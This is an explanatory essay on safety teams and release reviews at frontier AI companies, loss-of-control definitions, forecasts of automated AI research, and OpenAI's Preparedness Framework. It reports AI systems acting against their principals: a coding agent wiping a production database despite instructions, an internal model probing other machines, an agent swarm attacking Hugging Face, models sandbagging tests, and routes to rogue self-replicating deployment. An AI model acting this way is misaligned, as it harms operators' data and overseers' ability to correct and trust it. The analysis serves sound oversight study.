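# Safety teams and release reviews inside frontier AI companies as a check on reckless deployment

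## What loss of control means, and who reviews AI models inside the companies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest reached so far. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build such models. A company's frontier safety team consists of the employees who test new models for severe risks, build safeguards, or advise on whether a model may go ahead. A company's release review is the procedure it uses to decide whether a model may go to outside users, and on what conditions.

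People who fear that AI development is moving too fast often see safety teams and release reviews inside AI companies as the most immediate check on it. They most fear loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, contain or shut down AI systems whose actions they do not want.

### The life of a model

Every frontier model starts as a neural network, which consists of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. During pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, states that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers don't write the resulting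 abilities into the model by hand, so they have to find out after training what it can do.

The next stage is post-training, in particular reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may reflect which answers people prefer or the result of an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Many current models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and staff can read those steps for signs of trouble.

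A score is only a proxy for what the developer wanted, and training favours whatever earns a high score. In one experiment that the Safety Report describes, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place and ignored the coin. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, and the word also refers to the work of achieving this. A model whose goals conflict with those intentions is misaligned.

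Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then combine the model with other software. An AI agent is a model equipped to act on a goal given in ordinary language. It has tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, and it works in a loop, planning a step, carrying it out, reading the result and planning the next. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still decides whether to follow it, but an agent with access to a company's servers may act on a bad idea before anyone reviews it.

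A company's own employees are often the first to use its new AI model for real work, a practice called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced future systems would all be used this way first. Outsiders see little of it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a drug company must submit its protocols to the American regulator before and during trials, whereas an AI developer's legal duties begin mainly when it releases a system outside the company.

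A company may release a model externally in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the unreleased model might reach the company's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a company's own policy demands stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on September 1. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would watch how Astra performed among a small group of organisations before widening access, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3. OpenAI's staff had therefore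 worked for at least two weeks before the release with a model they already suspected of such abilities, and a review held only at release would have missed that period.

### Three degrees of lost control

Definitions of loss of control differ over how much has to go wrong. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, control is lost when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, wrote that a model that cheats on a test arguably meets the European definition already, because its user could not reliably direct it to do the task. They thought it implausible that any system then on the market would meet the stricter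 definition. Two people can therefore agree on the facts of an event and still disagree about whether anyone lost control. It helps to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

The mildest form of loss of control is a single unauthorised act. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a production database although its instructions explicitly ruled out any changes. Regaining control of the agent was simple, but by then the data was gone.

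*The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers a formal test for such acts. Let s_t be the state of the environment at time t, a_t the action the agent executes, and A(s_t) the set of actions its operator has authorised in that state. The agent is out of control if, at some t, a_t lies outside A(s_t), the action changes something observable in the environment, and no safeguard interrupts the change. An agent does not meet the test if it only considers an unauthorised action or if a safeguard blocks its attempt.

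Auditors can apply this formal test by checking records, without guessing at the model's reasoning. But the test misses some behaviour. OpenAI describes a model in internal use that found a resource missing and began connecting to other running machines without a good reason. It reached some in its own user's area and tried but failed to reach others belonging to OpenAI employees. The failed attempts fall outside the formal test, though a safety researcher would surely want to know about them. The test also depends on someone having set the right limits on what the model is authorised to do. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an Amazon Web Services coding agent, given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. According to the paper, the system was working as designed. If the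 agent's authorisation covered the deletion, the deletion would pass the formal test.

A system that persists and spreads despite its developer's efforts to stop it is far more serious. For example, an agent might copy its own weights to rented servers outside the company, pay the rent with stolen money, and start a new copy whenever engineers find and delete an old one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, breaks this down into four abilities: obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access while evading human control for long periods.

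METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how close the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had come to this between mid-February and mid-March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the plausible robustness to grow substantially within months, so this judgement about what could have happened will date quickly.

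Loss of control is irreversible when no effort to regain control can succeed. This would be the case if, for example, AI systems ran so much of the world's computing, finance and power supply, and protected their position so well, that every attempt to switch them off failed. Nothing like this has happened, and experts disagree about whether it could. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report* consider even human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first.

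Loss of control can begin without an escape. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats a gradual onset as most likely, and Bollinger and colleagues describe how it might happen. As agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never intended to give away.

Stix and colleagues derived a comparable scale from a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of lost control and could estimate the economic damage in 12. They call harm below roughly $1.4 billion "deviation" and greater harm that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, "bounded" loss of control. They reserve "strict" loss of control for human extinction, the outcome in four of the 12 scenarios. Irreversible loss of control is a broader category than strict loss, since people might survive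 but be unable to regain control.

### When deployment is reckless

Reckless deployment means putting a model to use, even only inside the company, when the developer knows, or has avoided finding out, that the evidence does not show its safeguards are adequate. This definition puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a deployment can be reckless even if nobody has proved that the safeguards fail.

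A frontier company that never tests its model is reckless, even if it can truthfully say it knew of no weakness. Most leading developers now run tests for the relevant abilities, so a company that skips them has avoided finding out. Under this definition, the maker of a small translation model who had no reason to suspect a weakness is not reckless, though they may have been careless, which is a lesser fault.

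A company that tested, got an alarming result and deployed the model anyway has no such excuse. Whether it was reckless depends on whether it really ignored the result, since tests can be faulty and engineers may have fixed the problem after the test. A manager who overrules a test for reasons that colleagues can read and dispute is not doing the same thing as one who hides the result, though outsiders will usually struggle to tell which happened.

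People disagree about how to judge a company that tests a model, finds a remaining risk, knowingly accepts it and publishes that fact. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released in May, provides for this case. If the residual risk exceeds the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk falls within that level, the company documents why it is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification.

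The case for calling this responsible is that every useful technology leaves some risk, so demanding none would forbid release altogether, and that publication lets others find the mistakes. The case against it is that the company chooses the acceptable level of risk and collects the revenue, while people who never agreed to this bear part of the risk. Both sides can cite OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The addition was candid, but customers received the full caveat only after they had the model.

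A company can disclose its safeguards fully and still deploy recklessly, because the definition depends on whether the safeguards are adequate. The main disagreement is over who sets the standard for adequacy. If competent people outside the company would also accept the standard, accepting the remaining risk looks like ordinary judgement. The decision is much harder to defend if the company wrote the standard alone and can rewrite it before the next release.

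### Who does the checking

The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for a severe loss of control: AI systems have sufficient capabilities, they have a propensity to use them harmfully, and they are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. The work of safety staff divides roughly along the same lines.

Alignment researchers work on propensity, or what a model tends to do. They study how training produces unwanted goals, look for training methods that avoid this, and examine a model's internal workings and chains of thought for warning signs. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do at its worst, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. They have to draw out the model's full ability, which is hard, so OpenAI treats a single round of these tests as a lower bound on what the model may do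 in real use.

Security staff limit the opportunity for harm by encrypting the model's weights, restricting who can reach them, and running models inside sandboxes, which are computing environments with limited connections to the outside. They used to guard mainly against thieves and spies, but now an AI agent working inside the company's own network is a possible intruder too. Misuse monitoring starts once people are using the model. Automatic classifiers flag suspicious activity, and human investigators follow it up.

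All four groups produce evidence. Security staff do so by attacking their own defences to find weaknesses, and they also have some practical power because they control access. But the formal say in a release belongs to a committee that weighs what the others have found. OpenAI's committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations. An evaluator may know more about a model's dangers than anyone else at the company and have no say in its release beyond submitting a report.

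Whether safety teams and release reviews are a check on reckless deployment depends on whether staff can stop a model and whether they can see the danger in time. Most of the disagreement is about these two questions. Staff are paid by the company whose product they judge, and competition gives that company reasons to economise on safeguards that take time or money. Tests may also miss the danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bollinger and colleagues add that most checking happens in the laboratory before deployment, while trouble may start later, when the system runs alongside old software it was never tested with and is used by operators who do not fully understand it.

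Whether employees can stop a dangerous model and whether anyone can detect the danger in time are separate questions. Staff with an absolute veto will still approve a dangerous model if their tests miss the danger, and management may overrule staff who do detect it. Anyone who doubts that employees can stop a model has reason to look to outside evaluators and the law. Giving more people a vote is less likely to resolve doubts about detection, which more naturally lead to the view that companies should slow down until the tests improve.

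## How soon control could be lost, according to those who build the systems

Several people who run frontier AI companies, or lead research inside them, have put dates on what they fear, and most of these dates fall in 2027 or 2028. Most refer to either the damage that misaligned agents could do or the automation of AI research. Readers often take them for forecasts of when people will lose control of AI, but that conclusion requires further argument.

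### What the short estimates date

The shortest estimate comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the July attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote in September 2026, so his window runs from March to September 2027.

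Amodei was estimating when a capability would arrive. For the damage to occur, a company would also have to build such a swarm, leave it about as misaligned as the July agents, and fail to contain it. The result would resemble the system described earlier, which persists and spreads despite its developer's efforts to stop it. Amodei did not claim that nobody could ever clean up the botnet, and he gave no probability.

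He also wrote that pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, might give the world "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If it did, and researchers used the time to advance alignment, he thought the risk would fall greatly. He evidently believes those levels are close enough for a year or two to matter, but he did not say when he expects them.

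OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, became more specific about timing over the autumn. In September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems carry out the research that produces more capable AI systems. He gave the timeframe only as "the next few years". In November, according to The Free Press Journal, he warned that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports his concern that such a burst of better training methods could outpace researchers' ability to monitor the models.

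Pachocki bases his reasoning on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a common yardstick and published OpenAI's own figures, which use the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece a probability of about 37% (on a geometric average) and GPT-4 about 40%. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics one after another. Pachocki thinks models could make similar progress in deep learning research, because researchers there have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

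The analogy is weak in one respect, because mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, whereas someone with a new idea for pretraining has to pay for experiments to learn whether it works at scale. Perplexity is also a partial measure. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. OpenAI's curve improved steeply in 2026, but The Free Press Journal notes that the company credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

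OpenAI has a later date for a more complete form of automation. In October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the company set a goal of building an AI system that can run independent research projects by March 2028. This date is a target rather than a forecast. OpenAI is spending money to meet it, and nobody there has published the odds of success.

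The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement. This requires more than OpenAI's target, which could be met with people still choosing the projects.

More than 20 researchers, including Pachocki, Clark and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were more guarded in a September 2026 paper. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame.

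Any of these events could happen while people remained in control. Clark's successor model, for instance, might be built entirely by other AI systems and still do what its owners want.

### Later dates and doubts

People outside the companies tend to give much later dates, though often for a different event. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record, about artificial general intelligence. It defined this strictly, as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

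A forecast of 2050 for that event is compatible with a forecast of 2028 for automated AI research, because AI systems might take over the training of new models long before they beat good lawyers, managers and therapists at everything. Still, anyone who expects general intelligence in 2050 probably doubts that automated research will speed up AI progress as much as Clark or Pachocki think possible. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

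Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of current methods, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the trends behind the short estimates should level off before AI matches people across the board. But Pachocki thinks an AI system becomes very dangerous once it surpasses enough human capabilities, possibly including breaking into computers, even if it doesn't match people at everything.

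Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the economics of AI training, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards. Letting models reason for longer improves their results at rapidly rising cost, and reinforcement learning helps mainly where a program can check the answer. Ord acknowledges that new computing power and better engineering may counteract the slowdown. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was, since on his reading the scores of OpenAI's models on real research tasks had stayed flat.

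Some researchers at the large companies also have doubts. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) of Meta warned that self-improvement is fraught with danger and "may take time to fully achieve". They would rather build AI systems that work with human researchers at every stage, from ideas to experiments. They gave no date, but their proposal is a reminder that companies choose to pursue full automation.

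### What task lengths measure

Many estimates that control could be lost soon rely on METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in 50% of attempts. A model with a four-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people four hours.

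GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it has too few long tasks to measure longer horizons reliably. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

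METR's January 2026 figures put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Anthropic later gave a figure of roughly four months, and UK AISI found 4.2 months on a stricter version of the measure that requires success in 80% of attempts.

A four-month doubling time means task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. Suppose a company finishes a model with a 16-hour horizon and spends six weeks reviewing it. In that time the frontier horizon grows about 27%, to roughly 20 hours. After a year it has grown eightfold, to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. After two years it has grown 64-fold, to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. These results depend heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it grows about 17-fold in a year. If it doubles every seven months, it grows only a little over threefold.

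In this example, the company loses little of its standing during a six-week review, and the reviewers' tests become only slightly outdated. A policy that the company revises every two years would become badly outdated between revisions.

However, the length of task a model can complete is not a direct measure of how dangerous it is, partly because the model fails half its attempts at that length. If we assume for simplicity that a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, one with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would achieve 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. An agent that has to avoid detection at every step of a long theft needs the 99% reliability. But a swarm that can succeed even after losing most of its members may manage with 50%, and Amodei was worried about a swarm.

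METR's tasks are also well specified, and no defender is trying to stop the model. The horizon also doesn't measure what a model tends to do or what access it has. Deleting a production environment, as the Amazon agent did, doesn't require a horizon of weeks. A model with a horizon of months could be harmless if it did only what its users wanted.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of automation, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "led". That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work counted as led by Claude.

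Counting code is easier but less informative. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In the discussion around an analysis of that figure by Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter explained that when code takes less work to write, a team can test more product ideas, but it finds good ones about as often as before.

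At OpenAI, people still do the work that is hardest to specify. According to Fortune (2026), the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, and several teams stopped holding office hours because agents now handle much of the troubleshooting. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers gave to agents.

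The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

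METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic had made about two years of historical progress in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though non-AI factors had probably influenced its start.

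The headline figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and that it got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR judged AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training.

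The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its safety framework, the published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's threshold is met when progress runs twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

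Anthropic's public estimates stayed below that threshold for months. Its August risk report described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2", and its September system card found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, interprets METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

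In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On METR's assessment, a model can therefore speed up research considerably and still pose little immediate risk of catastrophe.

Cotra also worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would need to be for AI to double the pace of progress. Let overall capability be C × M, where C is training compute and M is the gain from better algorithms. Capability then grows at the rate g_C + g_M, the sum of the original growth rates of C and M. Doubling that rate while compute grows as before requires M to grow 2 + g_C/g_M times as fast. If compute grows between half as fast as algorithms and equally fast, the multiplier is 2.5 to 3. Cotra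 uses a slightly wider range of 2 to 3.

Developing new algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the desired gain, so a two- to threefold gain requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The two figures are close, but this is weak evidence because the employees were answering informal polls and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

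### From automated research to lost control

The argument from these measurements to an early loss of control has several premises, and most short statements of it omit some.

The argument begins with the claim that AI systems will soon do nearly all the work of AI research. The trends in task length and in Anthropic's index support this claim. The objection is that these trends mostly reflect the parts of research that are easy to hand over. Someone still has to decide which questions justify a large training run, and judging by OpenAI's figures, agents have barely begun to do that. Defenders of the claim can answer that until recently agents could not do the coding either.

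Automated research must then produce improvements that keep leading to further improvements. Suppose each improvement makes possible another that is r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to twice the first one. If r is 0.9, they still shrink toward zero but add up to ten times the first. The loop sustains itself only if r is 1 or more, and then only until chips, electricity or ideas run short. The pace of progress could double whether or not the loop sustains itself.

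Cotra notes that naively extrapolating the compounding gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The main objection is that experiments need computing power, which AI researchers cannot get by thinking faster. Pachocki observes that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to more computing power. METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would slow Anthropic over the next year, but thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

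For control to be lost, safety research must also fall behind. A machine able to improve pretraining could also improve alignment and monitoring, and OpenAI plans to use its automated researcher for this. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects such help but thinks it unlikely to match the full potential acceleration in pretraining. One reason to agree with him is that researchers can measure improvement in pretraining by lower perplexity but have no single measure of whether a model has become trustworthy.

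A further premise is that the resulting systems will be misaligned badly enough to resist correction, which might not be true. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and such improvement could continue. But he also warns that models may not apply the values they learned in training to unfamiliar situations, and that nobody has a satisfactory theory of when this happens. The disagreement is therefore about how far good behaviour today predicts good behaviour from a much more capable model.

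Finally, control would be lost only if people failed to respond in time. Companies could delay training, withhold a model from internal use or disconnect it, and defenders could use equally capable AI to protect computers. Pachocki considers the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly. But those models might themselves need containing, which is also an argument against training them quickly.

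Someone who gave each of these five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of all five at about 33%. At 95% each, it would be about 77%. This does not refute the short estimates, but it shows why two people can agree that AI will automate research in 2028 and differ widely over the risk of losing control in 2029. Even if all five premises hold, loss of control could follow automation by a few months or many years.

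### How far to trust the insiders

The best reason to listen to people inside the companies is that they see models the public does not. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models, and thezvi notes that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The insiders who had been warning of faster progress were closer to METR's eventual estimate than well-informed outsiders were. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

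Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they belong to a small circle and their opinions are not independent. People who think AI will stall have little reason to join a frontier company, and those who join share data, colleagues and assumptions. Amodei's essay links to Pachocki's as evidence that self-improvement is beginning across the industry, and Pachocki's November essay links to Amodei's in support of shared safety measures. Pachocki and Clark also put their names to the same September paper.

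They also have money at stake, although it is not obvious which way this biases them. A warning that a product may soon transform the world can also advertise it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, shares the worry about advanced models, but he said OpenAI's warnings might look like self-interested hype unless the company disclosed more of its reasons for them, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for slower progress. In its filing for investors, which thezvi quotes, the company said this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

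But a company can also gain by understating its speed. Under Anthropic's policy, reaching the factor of two brings demanding duties. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the August report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. It also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it was hardly hiding an alarming finding, but the public version was still more reassuring. In May, METR (2026) had already complained in its review that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated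 research.

Outside checks help, but they have limits. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. That worry is reasonable if speed is the danger, but the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of examining its data.

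In May 2025, Jakub Pachocki thought AI systems able to create software "almost autonomously" might arrive that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*. Rodriguez recounts that by late 2025 Anthropic claimed Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging application. That fits the forecast, if one accepts a company's account of its own demonstration. But the forecast was premature as a description of everyday work, because GPT-5, released that August, still failed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person three and a half hours.

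The other forecast was OpenAI's October 2025 plan to have an AI system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal, based on its own definition and measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Many of the longer tasks still needed human help.

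Two forecasts from one company are a small sample, but they suggest that insiders' predictions about capabilities a year or less ahead are worth taking seriously, with some allowance for generous definitions. They are a poor guide to the reliability of forecasts about losing control. Those forecasts depend on how AI systems will behave and how people will respond, and insiders have no comparable record of predicting either.

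## How release reviews work, and the case for them

To decide what to do with a newly trained model, a company needs more than forecasts about loss of control. It has to settle in advance which test results should delay or stop a model, and who has the authority to act on them. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives OpenAI's answers. Other frontier companies have safety frameworks too, and OpenAI acknowledges that parts of its own resemble Anthropic's or draw on Meta's.

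### What counts as too dangerous

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident could do seventy times the minimum damage for what Stix and colleagues call "bounded" loss of control and still not meet OpenAI's definition. The company says its other safeguards also address lesser harms.

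OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It adds a capability to the list only if the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm and staff can measure it. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

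OpenAI's tracked categories do not include a model's ability to survive, copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, which it would need to persist and spread. OpenAI considers the threat models for this ability immature, so it places it among its "research categories", which staff study but have set no thresholds for. Its reviews therefore address loss of control mostly indirectly, through a model's skill at hacking or AI research. The framework does provide for a report on safeguards against misalignment whenever a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category.

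Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations. It could do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can develop working "zero-day" exploits of all levels of severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. These exploits attack flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also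 Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

A model is rated High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means full automation of AI research. One sign would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other would be OpenAI making generational improvements, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keeping up that pace for several months.

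The second sign would come late, because at four weeks per generation OpenAI would go through about three generations in the first three months, before anyone could call the acceleration sustained. Anthropic's threshold is only a doubling of the pace, though against a different baseline, so two companies in the same position could differ widely in how close to danger they said they were.

The framework's first version also had Low and Medium thresholds, which OpenAI dropped because it didn't use them in operational decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objected that the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were.

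### From test result to decision

Evaluators begin with automated tests, for which OpenAI has already set indicative scores. They try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, using its strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that rarely refuses requests. They can follow up with "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outside organisations.

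The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores, which lets it correct for a faulty test, but it could also use this discretion to explain away an inconvenient result.

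Once a model crosses a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each with safeguards, and estimate how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. To show that malicious users can't cause the harm, they may argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under pressure, that monitoring would catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

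The framework treats misaligned models separately. Staff may argue that the model can't cause harm by itself, that it reliably acts on human values or instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that the system leaves it no means to act. They can test the oversight by training an agent to misbehave, or having a person pose as a misbehaving agent, and checking whether the monitors notice.

The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, requests more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but complains that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. The framework would not resolve a disagreement between two honest reviewers who read the same report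 and differed on whether one chance in a thousand was sufficiently small.

OpenAI's management can reject the group's advice. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without consulting the group. The framework says the group has no power to "filibuster".

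The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above management and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework doesn't require the committee's approval before a release, so a reversal might come after customers already have the model.

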